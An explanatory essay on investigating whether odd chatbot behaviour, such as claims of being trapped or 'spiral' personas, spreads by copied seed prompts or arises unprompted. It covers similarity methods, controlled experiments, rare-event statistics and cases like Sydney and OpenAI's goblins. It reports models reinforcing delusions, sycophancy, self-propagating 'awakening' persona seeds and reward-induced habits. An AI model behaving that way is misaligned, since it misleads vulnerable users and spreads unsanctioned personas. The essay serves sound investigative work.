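Suppose an investigator collects five versions of a harmless prompt. Version A reads: "Pretend you are a lighthouse keeper on a quiet island. Tell me what you saw last night. Give the lamp a name. Use that name in a weather report." The others differ slightly:

| Version | Date of post | Differences from version A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 March | None |
| B | 6 March | "Retort" instead of "report" |
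| C | 5 March | "Retort"; adds "Mention the goat twice" before the lamp sentence |
| D | 2 March | "Retort"; adds the goat sentence; lacks "Give the lamp a name" |
| E | 11 March | "Triangular" instead of "quiet" |

A common way to compare texts is to cut each one into overlapping sequences of words. Taken three at a time, the closing words "name in a weather report" give "name in a", "in a weather" and "a weather report". The Jaccard similarity of two texts is then:

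Jaccard similarity = sequences found in both texts ÷ different sequences found in either

The closing words of A and B share two of four sequences, a similarity of 0.5. The full prompts share 26 of 28, or 0.93. One wrong word lowers a short text's score much more than a long one's, so a cut-off that suits long prompts will miss copies of short ones.

Five prompts make only ten pairs, but 100,000 make about 5 billion. MinHash is a shortcut for large collections. A formula turns each sequence into an effectively random number, and the computer keeps only the smallest number for each text. Two such formulas might give these results for the closing words:

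| Sequence | Found in | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| name in a | A and B | 7 | 2 |
| in a weather | A and B | 3 | 8 |
| a weather report | A | 5 | 6 |
| a weather retort | B | 1 | 4 |

Under the first formula, the smallest number is 3 for A and 1 for B, so the texts do not match. Under the second, it is 2 for both, so they match. A match occurs whenever the smallest number across both texts belongs to a sequence they share. Two of the four sequences are in both texts, so the texts will match half the time, which is their Jaccard similarity. With 200 formulas, the share of matches will usually be within 0.07 of the true similarity.

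The computer can then avoid most of the comparisons, for example by splitting each text's 200 numbers into 40 groups of five and comparing only texts that match on all five numbers in at least one group. Versions B and C, with a similarity of 0.76, would almost certainly meet that test, while two texts with a similarity of 0.2 would have about a 1% chance.

Comparing word sequences misses paraphrases. "You look after the light on a peaceful isle; describe your evening" shares no three-word sequence with version A, though it asks for much the same thing. An embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text according to its meaning, would put the two close together. It would do the same for prompts from two people who had separately decided to ask about lighthouses. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same weakness in similarity scores for chatbot replies. Embeddings are useful for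 finding prompts worth reading, but a high similarity score is poor evidence that one prompt came from the other.

Overlapping words can mislead too. *Memes Online* (Simmons, Adamic and Adar, 2011) examined data for August 2008 to April 2009 from MemeTracker, which Leskovec, Backstrom and Kleinberg built to follow phrases through news stories and blog posts. Software had sorted 310,547 distinct quotations into 71,568 clusters of similar wording. One cluster combined remarks by Barack Obama and John McCain, who had used the idiom "lipstick on a pig" 19 months apart.

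Simmons and colleagues tried two ways to remove such accidents. They first kept only posts that linked to another post in the same cluster. This gave convincing cases of copying but left only 3% of the mentions. They then used mentions from the five days around each cluster's busiest period, which retained 46% but made it less certain that the posts were related. For chatbot prompts, the closest equivalent of a link is a user who names the source. An investigator who accepts only those cases will identify copying reliably but miss most of it.

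### Why shared errors matter more than shared text

Scholars who study manuscripts work out which handwritten copies came from which by looking for shared errors. If two copies contain the same unlikely mistake, both probably inherited it from an earlier copy. Shared correct text isn't evidence of common descent, because every accurate copy has it, whatever route it took from the original.

News quotations are a modern example. In August 2008, Obama said of Osama bin Laden that McCain would not even "follow him to the cave where he lives". Simmons and colleagues found an incorrect version, such as "go to the cave", in 84% of mentions. Writers who quoted the sentence correctly could have taken it from the speech, a transcript or another article. So many identical mistakes suggest that few of the writers who misquoted it had checked the speech. The error apparently came from one or more people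 live-blogging as Obama spoke.

In the lighthouse example, B, C and D all have "retort", so they probably descend from one copy with that typo. C and D also both have the goat, which is arbitrary enough to be the same kind of evidence even though it isn't an error. A and E both have "report" and no goat, but the original was probably the same, so these similarities don't show that A and E descend from a shared later copy.

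The simplest history is that one person introduced the typo, which produced B, a second added the goat, and a third left out the lamp sentence. The wording alone does not show whether "quiet" or "triangular" came first. E could be the oldest text, although it was the last to appear.

Overall similarity would be a worse guide than the typo, which links B to D. B has a Jaccard similarity of 0.74 with E but only 0.61 with D, because D has gained one sentence and lost another.

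An error is useful for tracing copies if two people are unlikely to make it independently and later copiers are unlikely to correct it. "Quite" for "quiet" would be weak evidence because many people make that mistake. Some of the Facebook posts that Adamic and colleagues studied contained the words "ago comment like unlike write", which came from the buttons below an earlier post. Anyone who selected too much text when copying would have picked up the same words, so two posts containing them need not be related. Two people are unlikely to write "retort" for "report" independently, but an attentive reader could correct it, so a version with "report" might still descend from B.

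A missing line is harder to restore word for word, but two people can lose the same line separately, most likely at the end of a text. For each Facebook text, Adamic and colleagues split the most popular version into four-word sequences and looked for each sequence in the other versions. On average, a sequence from the middle survived in 70.2% of the other versions, compared with 59.3% for the first sequence and 50.3% for the last. Two prompts may lack the same final line because two people each stopped selecting the text too soon.

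### Why the earliest surviving post may not be the ancestor

Version D has the earliest date, but it contains the instruction to "use that name" without mentioning a name first, so it must be a damaged copy of a fuller text that already existed on 2 March. Someone could have repaired D by inventing a sentence about a name, but to produce A, later users would also have had to correct the typo and remove the goat.

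A fuller version with both the typo and the goat therefore probably existed at least three days before C appeared. It may have circulated in a private chat, or its author may have deleted the post. To find it, the investigator can ask D's author where the prompt came from and search for "the goat" together with "retort".

The date of a post shows only that the version existed by then, but dates can still show that a tree is wrong. If C's author remembers inventing the goat on 5 March, D could not have contained it on 2 March. Either C's author is mistaken, D's author edited the post later, or D's date is wrong. A saved copy of D from early March would settle whether the post was edited or misdated.

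### Trees built from real copies

Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, tested whether software could reconstruct such a tree from 33 versions of a chain letter. Bennett had collected them between 1980 and 1995, when people passed these letters on as photocopies. When a copy became too faint, someone retyped it and introduced new errors. The collection contained 15 different titles and 25 different names for the letter's supposed author.

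They first tried a method that biologists use to line up matching parts of genes. It could not cope with two letters whose sentences were in a different order, and it wrongly grouped three short letters because short texts have fewer places in which to differ. They then used file compression instead, which saves space by storing repeated material only once. If two letters have a lot of text in common, compressing them together produces a much smaller file than the total for compressing them separately:

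relatedness = (compressed size of first letter + compressed size of second letter) ÷ compressed size of both together − 1

Two letters that compress to 600 bytes each and to 800 bytes together have a relatedness of 1,200 ÷ 800 − 1 = 0.5. Unrelated letters score about 0 and identical ones about 1, whatever their length.

In the resulting tree, letters with the same peculiarity nearly always fell on the same branch. For example, St Jude and the sum of $470,000 appeared only within one group. This supports the tree, but Bennett and colleagues had no independent record of who had copied whom. They also had to choose the tree's starting point themselves, because similarity scores don't show which letter came first. They placed it near one of the oldest dated letters, although only 14 of the 33 letters had dates.

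Letter 28 did not fit the tree. It belonged to the St Jude group, but it gave the sum as $70,000 and mentioned "Gen. Welch", a form of the name otherwise found only in an older part of the tree. Someone had apparently written it, or a closely related letter, with two different letters at hand. A tree can't show this because it allows each text only one parent. If a sixth lighthouse prompt had both the triangular island and the goat, the investigator should record two possible sources rather than assign the prompt to one branch.

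Adamic and colleagues worked on a far larger scale, using Facebook's own records. They followed 4,087 texts that users had reposted more than 460 million times, mostly by copying and pasting, up to October 2011. They grouped versions by comparing their four-word sequences using cosine similarity, which also accounts for how often each sequence occurs. To find a post's most likely parent, they chose the earlier post by one of the user's friends that needed the fewest character changes to match it. If several were equally close, they chose the most recent.

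One of these texts began "No one should die because they cannot afford health care". Users posted its main early version more than 470,000 times. About 89% of all copies were exact, and the rest introduced a change. Small, arbitrary changes make a lineage visible. For example, someone changed "the rest of the day" to "the next 24 hours" in the instruction about how long to leave the post up, and later copies on that branch kept the new wording.

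Even with Facebook's records, the researchers got many separate trees instead of one, because users had deleted some posts and others had spread through pages not belonging to individuals. Their rule also assumes that people copy from friends. An outsider tracing a prompt across several forums usually doesn't know who follows whom, and will probably find many more gaps.

Facebook users also merged texts. They joined an anti-bullying message with over 300,000 copies to one about a sick child, and people made more than 10,000 exact copies of the combination. Short phrases also moved between unrelated texts. Adamic and colleagues found 144 texts that had at least one version with a phrase of the form "95% of you won't copy this, but the 5% who … will". In 102 of them, the person who added the phrase had used it before or had a friend who had. A shared phrase may therefore show that one user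 had seen another's post, even if the rest of the prompt came from elsewhere.

*TerraLingua* (2026) offers a way to trace ideas that change too much for word matching. It simulated a world in which AI agents gather food and leave written notes. After each run, a language model read the notes and inferred which had developed from which. One lineage it drew began with records of first meetings between agents, continued through proposals to work together, and led to a formal protocol for sharing energy.

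An AI judge can recognise a paraphrase, but it may also infer copying between two notes that only share a subject. The number of links it finds depends on the confidence threshold. If it rates 40 possible links above 50% confidence and only 12 of them above 90%, the investigator can present either a dense family tree or a few scattered pairs. It is better to publish both results and check a sample of links against other evidence. In a simulation, logs can show whether an agent could have read the earlier note, but public posts rarely allow that check.

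### When people or models arrive at the same words

Sometimes users produce identical texts without copying each other's changes. One Facebook game asked people to repost a message with their place of birth at the end. Nearly every post contained a change, but thousands of people come from the same large cities, so many produced the same version. An investigator who treated "born in Chicago" as a shared error would have wrongly concluded that those posts were copied from one another.

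Prompts written by chatbots are a more serious problem. Users' prompts are normally better evidence of copying than the replies, but not if both users asked the same model to write or improve their prompts.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied texts that spread between AI agents, with each agent persuading the next to adopt an idea and pass it on. The texts they selected for spreading well had very similar themes, largely regardless of subject. For example, messages about whale conservation and about national dominance both used the language of persistence, consciousness and resonance, which also appears in the "spiral" personas that chatbot users reported in 2025.

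It would be easy to conclude that these texts had a common ancestor, or that the themes had survived because they helped the texts spread. To test the second idea, the researchers had a model write new texts on the same subjects, without selecting any for how well they spread:

| Theme | Texts selected for spreading | New, unselected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness or persistence | 99% | 96% |
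| Protocols and establishing order | 93% | 85% |
| Science-fiction "nodes" to align | 79% | 86% |
| Imitation technical language | 45% | 36% |
| Resonance, echoes or frequencies | 22% | 29% |
| A coming great unity | 14% | 50% |

Most of the themes were about as common without selection, so Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that they came mainly from the habits of the model that wrote the texts. Other tests suggested that the themes also helped the texts spread somewhat. Most of the other models they tried had similar habits, but Llama 3.3 did not. Some of the similarity came from the instructions. When the researchers removed wording that might have suggested the themes, the share of new texts mentioning consciousness or persistence fell from 96% to 53%. Two users who give a chatbot similar instructions may get similar prompts for the same reason.

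The experiments also showed that a real lineage can become hard to recognise, because a message's content often changed as agents passed it on in their own words. One text began as an argument for AI rights, but later agents passed on only the idea of a "Chain of Minds" in which each treats the next as real. Another began by praising American technology and came to describe the agents' dependence on ordinary Linux computers. Texts that agents copied word for word changed much less.

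Some messages also picked up wording from the default instructions of OpenClaw, the agent framework on which the researchers had modelled their setup. A late version of one text, for example, included "resourceful and direct", a phrase from those defaults. Two unrelated texts could pick up the same phrase this way, so an investigator should search the default instructions before treating an odd phrase as a sign that texts descend from the same original.

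Repeated rewriting can also bring a text back to an earlier form. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a model alter a small program, then alter the result, and so on for 300 steps. They accepted every valid change, so any bias towards particular versions came from the model. They ran 150 such chains, using 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs.

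In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different program structures, compared with about 143 for a conventional method that makes random changes. Many of the model's chains kept returning to the same few programs, and some alternated between two. Repetition varied widely by model. In a smaller comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six different programs in a chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on produced up to 301, counting the first.

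The study measured repetition within each chain, so it does not show how often unrelated texts end up alike. It also used a very simple programming language, but Gurkan and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary text, paraphrased repeatedly, often ended up alternating between two versions. If users repeatedly ask a chatbot to polish a prompt, a late copy may match an early one exactly. A tree based on similarity would then place the late copy near the beginning, many steps from its true position.

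### Comparing the likeness with independent texts

The investigator needs to know how similar two prompts are likely to be without copying. They can find out by having the same model write a set of prompts independently, then checking whether the suspicious pair is more alike than those prompts are to each other.

Suppose two users post prompts that a chatbot helped them write, and the prompts have a Jaccard similarity of 0.31. The investigator asks the same version of the model for a prompt with the same purpose 200 times, each in a clean session, which gives 19,900 pairs of independent texts. If 6% of those pairs score 0.31 or more, the similarity between the users' prompts is unremarkable. If none do, copying becomes a better explanation. The requests should vary in wording, as real users' requests would, because Gurkan and colleagues found that small differences in a request could greatly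 change how repetitive the model was.

The investigator also has to avoid the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, which here would mean treating the most similar pair of prompts as if it had been picked at random. A collection of 100 prompts contains 4,950 pairs, so the most similar one should be compared with the most similar pair in other sets of 100 independent texts.

Arbitrary details deserve more weight than themes. A model asked for a prompt about machine consciousness will probably write about memory and identity, but nothing in that request calls for a goat. If none of the 200 independent texts contains a goat, the true rate is probably below 1.5%, so a second prompt is unlikely to mention one by chance. Two or three unrelated details in common would be even stronger evidence of copying. To avoid noticing only the matches, the investigator should list the odd details in one prompt before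 reading the other.

Names and numbers are often the most useful details. Bennett and colleagues found that unfamiliar names changed most in the chain letters, probably because a letter still makes sense with a misspelt name, so the typist has no reason to notice the error. Two letters with the same strange spelling are therefore likely to be closely related. A name in a chatbot's text needs more caution, because the model may produce certain names often. If it does, those names will also recur in the independent texts.

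Even when two texts are far more alike than expected, the likeness may come from a conversation rather than copying. Bennett and colleagues' compression method once flagged two students' programming assignments as unusually similar, although their instructor saw no sign of copying. After being promised immunity, the students said they had discussed how to approach the problem but then worked separately. In a chatbot investigation, such a discussion would still rule out spontaneous emergence, because one user would have passed an idea to another. The investigator should ask both users whether they discussed the subject as well as whether they copied a prompt.

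## Trying to reproduce the behaviour with and without the suspected prompt

A prompt lineage can show that people copied a text, but not that the text caused the behaviour. To test whether it did, an investigator can repeatedly send the chatbot the suspected prompt and other prompts, and compare how often the behaviour appears. A factorial experiment does this for every combination of two or more factors, here the opening message and the model.

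### Choosing the openings and the models

Suppose many people report that a chatbot claims to be trapped, and some of them used the same 80-word prompt. The investigator would test three kinds of opening:

- the suspected seed, in exactly the words that users copied
- a neutral prompt of about the same length and on the same topic, such as a request to explain what a chatbot can and cannot do
- ordinary openings, drawn at random from a public collection of real conversations such as WildChat

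Each of the three openings goes to the implicated model, an earlier version of it and a model from another company. That makes nine combinations, and running each one 300 times gives 2,700 conversations.

The neutral prompt is necessary because any long instruction can change a model's behaviour. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a reminder meant to stop a model from seeing false correlations with an unrelated reminder of similar length. Both altered activity patterns inside the model related to structure and instructions, but only the reminder about false correlations substantially strengthened patterns linked to analysis and causal reasoning.

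Sometimes the content adds nothing measurable. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) tested a method for getting small coding models to repair their own errors. The real version succeeded on 10 test items, and a placebo with the content removed succeeded on 12. These numbers are too small to show that the placebo was better, but without the placebo, the 10 successes might have looked like evidence that the content worked.

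### Running the conversations

Every conversation should begin in a clean session with web search switched off. Otherwise the model may find posts about the behaviour and repeat them, as Grok 4 did with the "MechaHitler" meme.

The investigator should also use the same product as the people who reported the behaviour. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), an audit from Princeton University, compared ChatGPT's chat page with its API, the connection through which other software sends messages to a model. Graders scored each reply for negative behaviours such as reinforcing delusions. GPT-4o averaged 12.7 through the API and 7.4 on the chat page, while GPT-5 averaged 1.95 and 2.26. Testing only through the API would have exaggerated GPT-4o's problem on the chat page and slightly understated GPT-5's.

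Some behaviours appear only after several exchanges. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) followed up public anecdotes about distressed chatbots and found that, in conversations with WildChat openings, no model showed strong distress before the third turn. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected, chatbots described themselves as sentient much more often in longer conversations. This could be because long conversations bring out such claims or because the claims keep people talking. An experiment can separate these explanations by fixing the length in advance, for example at one, five and 20 turns.

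Longer tests also need a person or model to play the user. Kirgis and colleagues used another model, Kimi K2, and told it to be very trusting and to let itself be led into delusional thinking. Using a model makes the test practical to repeat, but the experiment then also tests the instructions given to that model. A fixed list of follow-up messages is less lifelike, but it keeps the user's later messages the same for all three openings.

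If the behaviour does not appear in clean sessions, the investigator can restore the reporter's chatbot memory and custom instructions, first separately and then together. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 people and tested how it affected sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) in personal advice. Adding a memory profile of the user raised sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, with no significant change in GPT 5.1. A behaviour can therefore be weaker in a clean session with some models but not with others.

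The effect of the extra text depends on more than its length. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often 14 models agreed with claims they should have challenged. A matching user profile placed just before the question raised the rate by about 7 percentage points. A conversation revealing someone's personality also raised it, even when it was the wrong person's, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. To control for memory, the investigator can add unrelated text of the same length, just as the neutral prompt controls for the seed.

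The record of each test conversation should include the same details as a user's report, plus the system prompt, if known, and the search and temperature settings. A product name is not enough. In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) criticise many studies of "ChatGPT-4" for not distinguishing the model from the website. Their own list of models pairs the name Gemini 2.5 Pro with the identifier of a Gemini 1.5 model, which leaves the reader unsure which one they ran.

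Publishing full transcripts helps others catch such mistakes. A reader of *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noticed that two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to know at once that they were both AIs. The reader suspected that the experiment had used a different system prompt from the one given in the post.

### Scoring without knowing the prompt

Someone who expects the suspected prompt to cause the behaviour may see it in an ambiguous reply. To prevent this, a colleague can replace each transcript's label with a random code, remove the opening message and shuffle the transcripts before anyone scores them. The scorers then apply the written case definition to the replies alone.

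The replies may still reveal the opening, for example by repeating a phrase from the seed. In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues removed the prompts, system messages and reasoning from 27 conversations held under three conditions. A program could still identify the condition from the remaining text 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance, so they called their scoring "prompt-masked" rather than fully blind. An investigator can check for this problem by asking the scorers to guess which opening each transcript had.

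A concrete definition of the behaviour also helps graders score it consistently. In the Princeton audit, the correlation between two human graders' scores was 0.68 for referring the user to outside help, which is easy to recognise, but only 0.09 for harmful advice. Defining the behaviour as "states that it is trapped or wants to escape" will produce more consistent scores than defining it as "sounds disturbing".

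### Reading the pattern of results

Imagine that the experiment gives these numbers of cases in 300 conversations:

| Opening | Implicated model | Earlier version | Another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected seed | 150 | 30 | 24 |
| Neutral prompt | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| Ordinary openings | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The seed is sufficient to produce the behaviour, at least some of the time, on all three models. It works five times as often on the implicated model as on the earlier version, so something about the newer model probably matters as well. The 12 cases with the neutral prompt show that the seed is not necessary, because the topic alone sometimes brings out the behaviour. Other results would need different explanations:

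| Result | Likely explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| As common with the neutral prompt as with the seed | The topic or length matters more than the seed's wording | Change the topic and length separately |
| Common with every opening, but only on the implicated model | A new tendency or a fault in that model | Compare dated versions and other products |
| Common with the seed, but only on the implicated model | The seed works because of something particular to that model | Try paraphrases of the seed |
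| No cases anywhere | The fault has ended, or the test lacks something the reporters had | Restore memory and custom instructions |

If the suspected prompt reproduces the behaviour, removing one sentence at a time can show which part is responsible. Developers do this with system prompts. Engadget reported that in July 2025 the team behind Grok ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments" and traced the chatbot's behaviour to particular lines, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

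Tests without a seed prompt can surprise people who know the model well. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Kyle Fish of Anthropic describes conversations between copies of Claude that ended in a state resembling spiritual bliss. Fish had expected this to take much more steering, but it happened with generic prompts. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* found a similar tendency in debates among seven models on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated itself under minimal prompting, the conversation tended to end in a style characteristic of the model rather than the topic.

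Reproducing the behaviour with or without the seed doesn't show what share of the public reports came from the seed. Suppose the seed works half the time, roughly the success rate in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* for a few prompts meant to "awaken" ChatGPT 5, and the behaviour appears without it in one in 100,000 conversations. Then 10 million conversations without the seed would produce 100 cases. If 200 people pasted the seed once each, they would add another 100, and half of all cases would be seeded. If 20,000 people pasted it, they would add 10,000, and the share would be 99%. The experiment would give the same results in both situations because it doesn't measure how many people used the seed.

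### What 300 runs without a case can rule out

If the true rate of the behaviour is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for medical trials:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the behaviour never appears in 300 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is 0.99%. The "rule of three" approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of runs, which gives 1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 60 of the 300 conversations lasted 20 turns, the limit for long conversations is about 5%.

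A limit of 1% is far too high to exclude a behaviour that would produce many public reports:

| True rate | Chance of at least one case in 300 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Cases in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 | 100 |

At the lowest rate, a hundred people could have the same strange conversation without copying anyone, yet an investigator who did 300 runs would almost certainly not see it.

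It makes sense to use most of the runs on ordinary openings. If the suspected prompt produces the behaviour half the time, 30 runs with it will usually be enough to show whether it works at all. If the behaviour appeared in 15 of those 30 runs, the 95% interval for the prompt's success rate would be about 31% to 69%.

The limit also applies only to the kind of conversation in the sample. Running "What should I cook tonight?" 300 times gives a limit for that question, while using 300 different openings gives a better estimate for ordinary use. When a medical study reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were. The same check is useful for chatbot tests, because a test that stops after one reply is likely to miss a behaviour that usually begins at turn seven.

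### Looking where the behaviour is likelier

An investigator who can't do 300,000 runs can test conversations in which the behaviour is more likely. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that the models it tested were especially likely to drift from their usual persona when users pressed them about their own consciousness. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about that subject, and in 1% of those, and no others, the chatbot claims to be trapped. The overall rate is then one in 100,000. A test of 300 conversations about consciousness would have a 95% chance of including a case, compared with 0.3% for 300 conversations chosen at random.

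But the result then no longer describes ordinary use. To convert the 1% into an overall rate, the investigator would need to know what share of conversations turn to the subject, which usually only the developer knows. The test would also miss cases that arise in other ways. If the investigator took the idea for the test from a viral post, the supposedly neutral conversations might repeat the suspected prompt's suggestion in different words.

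Test results can depend on the subject of the conversations, even when each subject is a sensible choice. In the Princeton audit, GPT-4o on the chat page showed more negative behaviour than positive behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, in all five conversations about conspiracies. Positive behaviour was more common in three of the five about mania or psychosis. An audit limited to either subject would have given a misleading picture of the model.

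Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to estimate rare behaviour from a smaller sample. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it will show the behaviour. They then extend the pattern among the ten most effective prompts to a larger number of prompts, using this score for a prompt with elicitation probability p:

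score = −log(−log p)

The score of the best prompt tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Suppose the best of 100 prompts produces the behaviour once in 10,000 tries, and the best of 1,000 produces it once in 1,000. On that line, the best of 10,000 would produce it about 0.6% of the time, and the best of 100,000 about 2%.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the greatest risk among 90,000 attempts to obtain dangerous information, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. Such forecasts can help investigators judge whether a behaviour could plausibly reach the public without a shared prompt. But the method assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones people actually send, and the result depends heavily on the ten prompts most likely to produce the behaviour. The most efficient way to measure such small probabilities also requires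 the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which outsiders often cannot obtain.

### Models from before the first public case

Once a behaviour is famous, a newly trained model's training data may include accounts of it. Investigators can avoid this problem by testing a preserved model whose training cutoff came before the first public case. If that model produces the behaviour with ordinary opening messages and no web search, posts about the outbreak cannot be the reason, although the model's developer could still have caused it in some other way. Models with publicly downloadable weights are best for this test because the investigator can keep a copy that no company can alter or withdraw.

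A model whose training cutoff predates the posts about the current case could still have learned the theme from stories about trapped and awakening machines, which people wrote long before chatbots existed. The cutoff also covers only the main training data. Developers train models further on selected examples, some of which may be newer.

A small amount of later training can bring out a persona without a seed prompt. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained the model Qwen3-8B on texts from a "bliss" persona and then asked it to continue neutral openings, such as a headline about a teenager winning a science competition. One of the resulting documents included the line "I am the Spiral, and I remember" and a request for readers to share it. The researchers deliberately trained the model on this persona, so the example doesn't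 show how often ordinary training has this effect.

The preserved model may fail to produce the behaviour for reasons unrelated to the texts it was trained on. For example, older models are often less capable. A newer model from the same family, trained without texts about the outbreak, would make a fairer comparison, but outsiders rarely have one.

### How Sydney reached later models

A publicly discussed persona can outlast the model that produced it. Sydney, for example, appeared in Microsoft's Bing search chatbot in early 2023 and became famous for its unusual attitude towards people. Microsoft changed the chatbot within weeks so that users could no longer bring Sydney back, but transcripts and articles about it remained online and entered the training data of later models.

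Milička and Bednářová asked 12 models from five companies to write children's fairy tales under three conditions: with no system prompt, with Bing's leaked original instructions, and with only the words "You are Sydney", to call up whatever the model had learned about the persona. Each story featured two of seven animals and served as a hidden metaphor for one of six topics, such as the relationship between humans and AI. Seven animals make 21 pairs, so the full set comes to 12 × 3 × 6 × 21 = 4,536 texts.

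The original instructions often failed to reproduce the Sydney persona. Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of 126 requests under them, and GPT-4o refused 25. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the stories but pointed out that it was Claude, not Sydney. An investigator should count refusals separately, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model can imitate the persona.

The original Sydney often repeated nearly identical phrases, probably because of a badly chosen setting for picking words. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not have that fault, but when given only the name Sydney, it wrote a passage in which two animals confess their fears in strings of short, parallel sentences. Milička and Bednářová interpret this as a trace of the original Sydney's style.

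That passage is suggestive but weak evidence on its own. Children's stories are full of repetition, and Claude may write that way under any name. Counting such phrases in the stories without a system prompt would give a baseline. The experiment would also need a prompt with another name, such as "You are Margaret", to test whether any difference comes from Sydney in particular. Some habits were common across models and personas. For example, the models tended to make an octopus stand for AI when a story included one.

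The corpus also lacks a clean comparison group from before Sydney became famous. It includes GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the families behind the original Sydney, but in versions from January 2024 and June 2023, whose later tuning could have included text about Sydney. Microsoft's own versions are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the original conversations.

In all of these results, the researchers asked for the Sydney persona by name. The results support the idea that later models can imitate Sydney on request, and they mean a short seed may work by pointing to text the model was trained on. They do not show that Sydney appears in conversations where nobody mentions it.

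### When the model changes before the test

A replication may also fail because it comes too late. In August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 launched, the benchmark SpiralBench tested how OpenAI's models responded to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In early October, Kirgis and colleagues ran 14 of the same opening prompts through the same two API endpoints, the addresses software uses to reach each model. Like SpiralBench, they used 20-turn conversations and an AI grader.

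GPT-4o behaved much as before, but GPT-5's results had reversed. It had shown about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, but showed much more positive than negative by October. An investigator who first tested the endpoint in October might have concluded that the August findings were wrong, although both tests may have been accurate.

The exact ratios are uncertain because each test had only 14 conversations. But GPT-4o's results were stable, so a change in method is less likely to have caused such a large reversal. OpenAI says the GPT-5 endpoint, gpt-5-chat-latest, points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses, so the company may have replaced the model between the two tests.

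The audit's conclusion that this makes safety testing of AI models "practically for naught" goes too far, since a result can still be accurate for the version and date of the test. Investigators should run a small test on the day the reports appear, save every transcript, and repeat the test each week. If the developer offers a dated version that it promises not to change, they should test that too. If the behaviour continues in the dated version but disappears from the "latest" endpoint, an update probably removed it.

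### Withdrawing a suspected cause and bringing it back

Medicine safety has a related way to test whether a drug caused a side effect in a single patient. In a positive dechallenge, the side effect stops after the patient stops the drug. In a positive rechallenge, it returns when the patient takes the drug again. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* (Hammad, Afsar and colleagues, 2023) ranks rechallenge among the strongest evidence of causation. Dechallenge counts for less because some illnesses come and go by themselves, and it is hard to interpret if the patient was also treated for the side effect.

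*Correlation versus Causation?* examined 226 reports of liver and bile-duct problems in people taking the painkiller flupirtine. The outcome of taking the drug again was known in 14 cases, and in 13 of those the problem returned or got worse. This supports a causal link, although people who took it again without trouble had less reason to report it. Recovery after stopping the drug was less clear evidence, because some patients may have stopped all their painkillers at once. Similarly, if a chatbot user clears the memory, deletes the custom instructions and rewrites the prompt all at once, and the behaviour stops, they can't tell which change stopped it.

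Traces of the earlier exposure can also spoil the test. In *Oral semaglutide-associated depression in a patient with type 2 diabetes mellitus*, doctors stopped the drug for two weeks before trying it again. About a quarter of the drug would still have been in the patient's body, so they treated the return of the depression as supporting evidence rather than confirmation. Similarly, a chatbot's memory can carry a seed's ideas into a new conversation after the user has deleted the old one.

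These tests are easier to run on chatbots than on patients. An investigator can hold 30 conversations with the suspected prompt and 30 without it, in clean sessions and in random order on the same day. An unannounced update halfway through would then affect both groups about equally. A developer can also reintroduce an old system prompt in a private test, or retrain a model without a suspected reward.

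Withdrawals in public are harder to interpret because they often remove more than one cause:

| Change | Spontaneous cases | Seeded cases |
|---|---|---|
| The developer removes the model | Stop | Stop |
| The developer blocks the seed but keeps the model | Continue | Fall, unless users paraphrase the seed |
| The developer restores the model for people who never saw the seed | Return | Do not return |

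If reports stop when a model is withdrawn, as some might after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the behaviour probably depended on that model. But the drop doesn't show whether users had copied a prompt, because a shared prompt would also stop working once nobody could use the model. The LessWrong post *persona self replication experiment* notes that seed prompts from the 2025 wave of "spiral" personas were still available after OpenAI ended the wave by changing its models. The prompts evidently needed a model that would respond to them, but that would be true whether they had started most of the cases or only a few.

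## What a developer's logs can settle: the goblin case at OpenAI

Unlike an outside investigator, a developer can examine the training that produced a model and logs that cover ordinary conversations as well as strange ones. OpenAI used both to find out why its models kept comparing things to goblins. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 29 April 2026) traces the habit to a reward used in training.

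### From a few complaints to a measured rise

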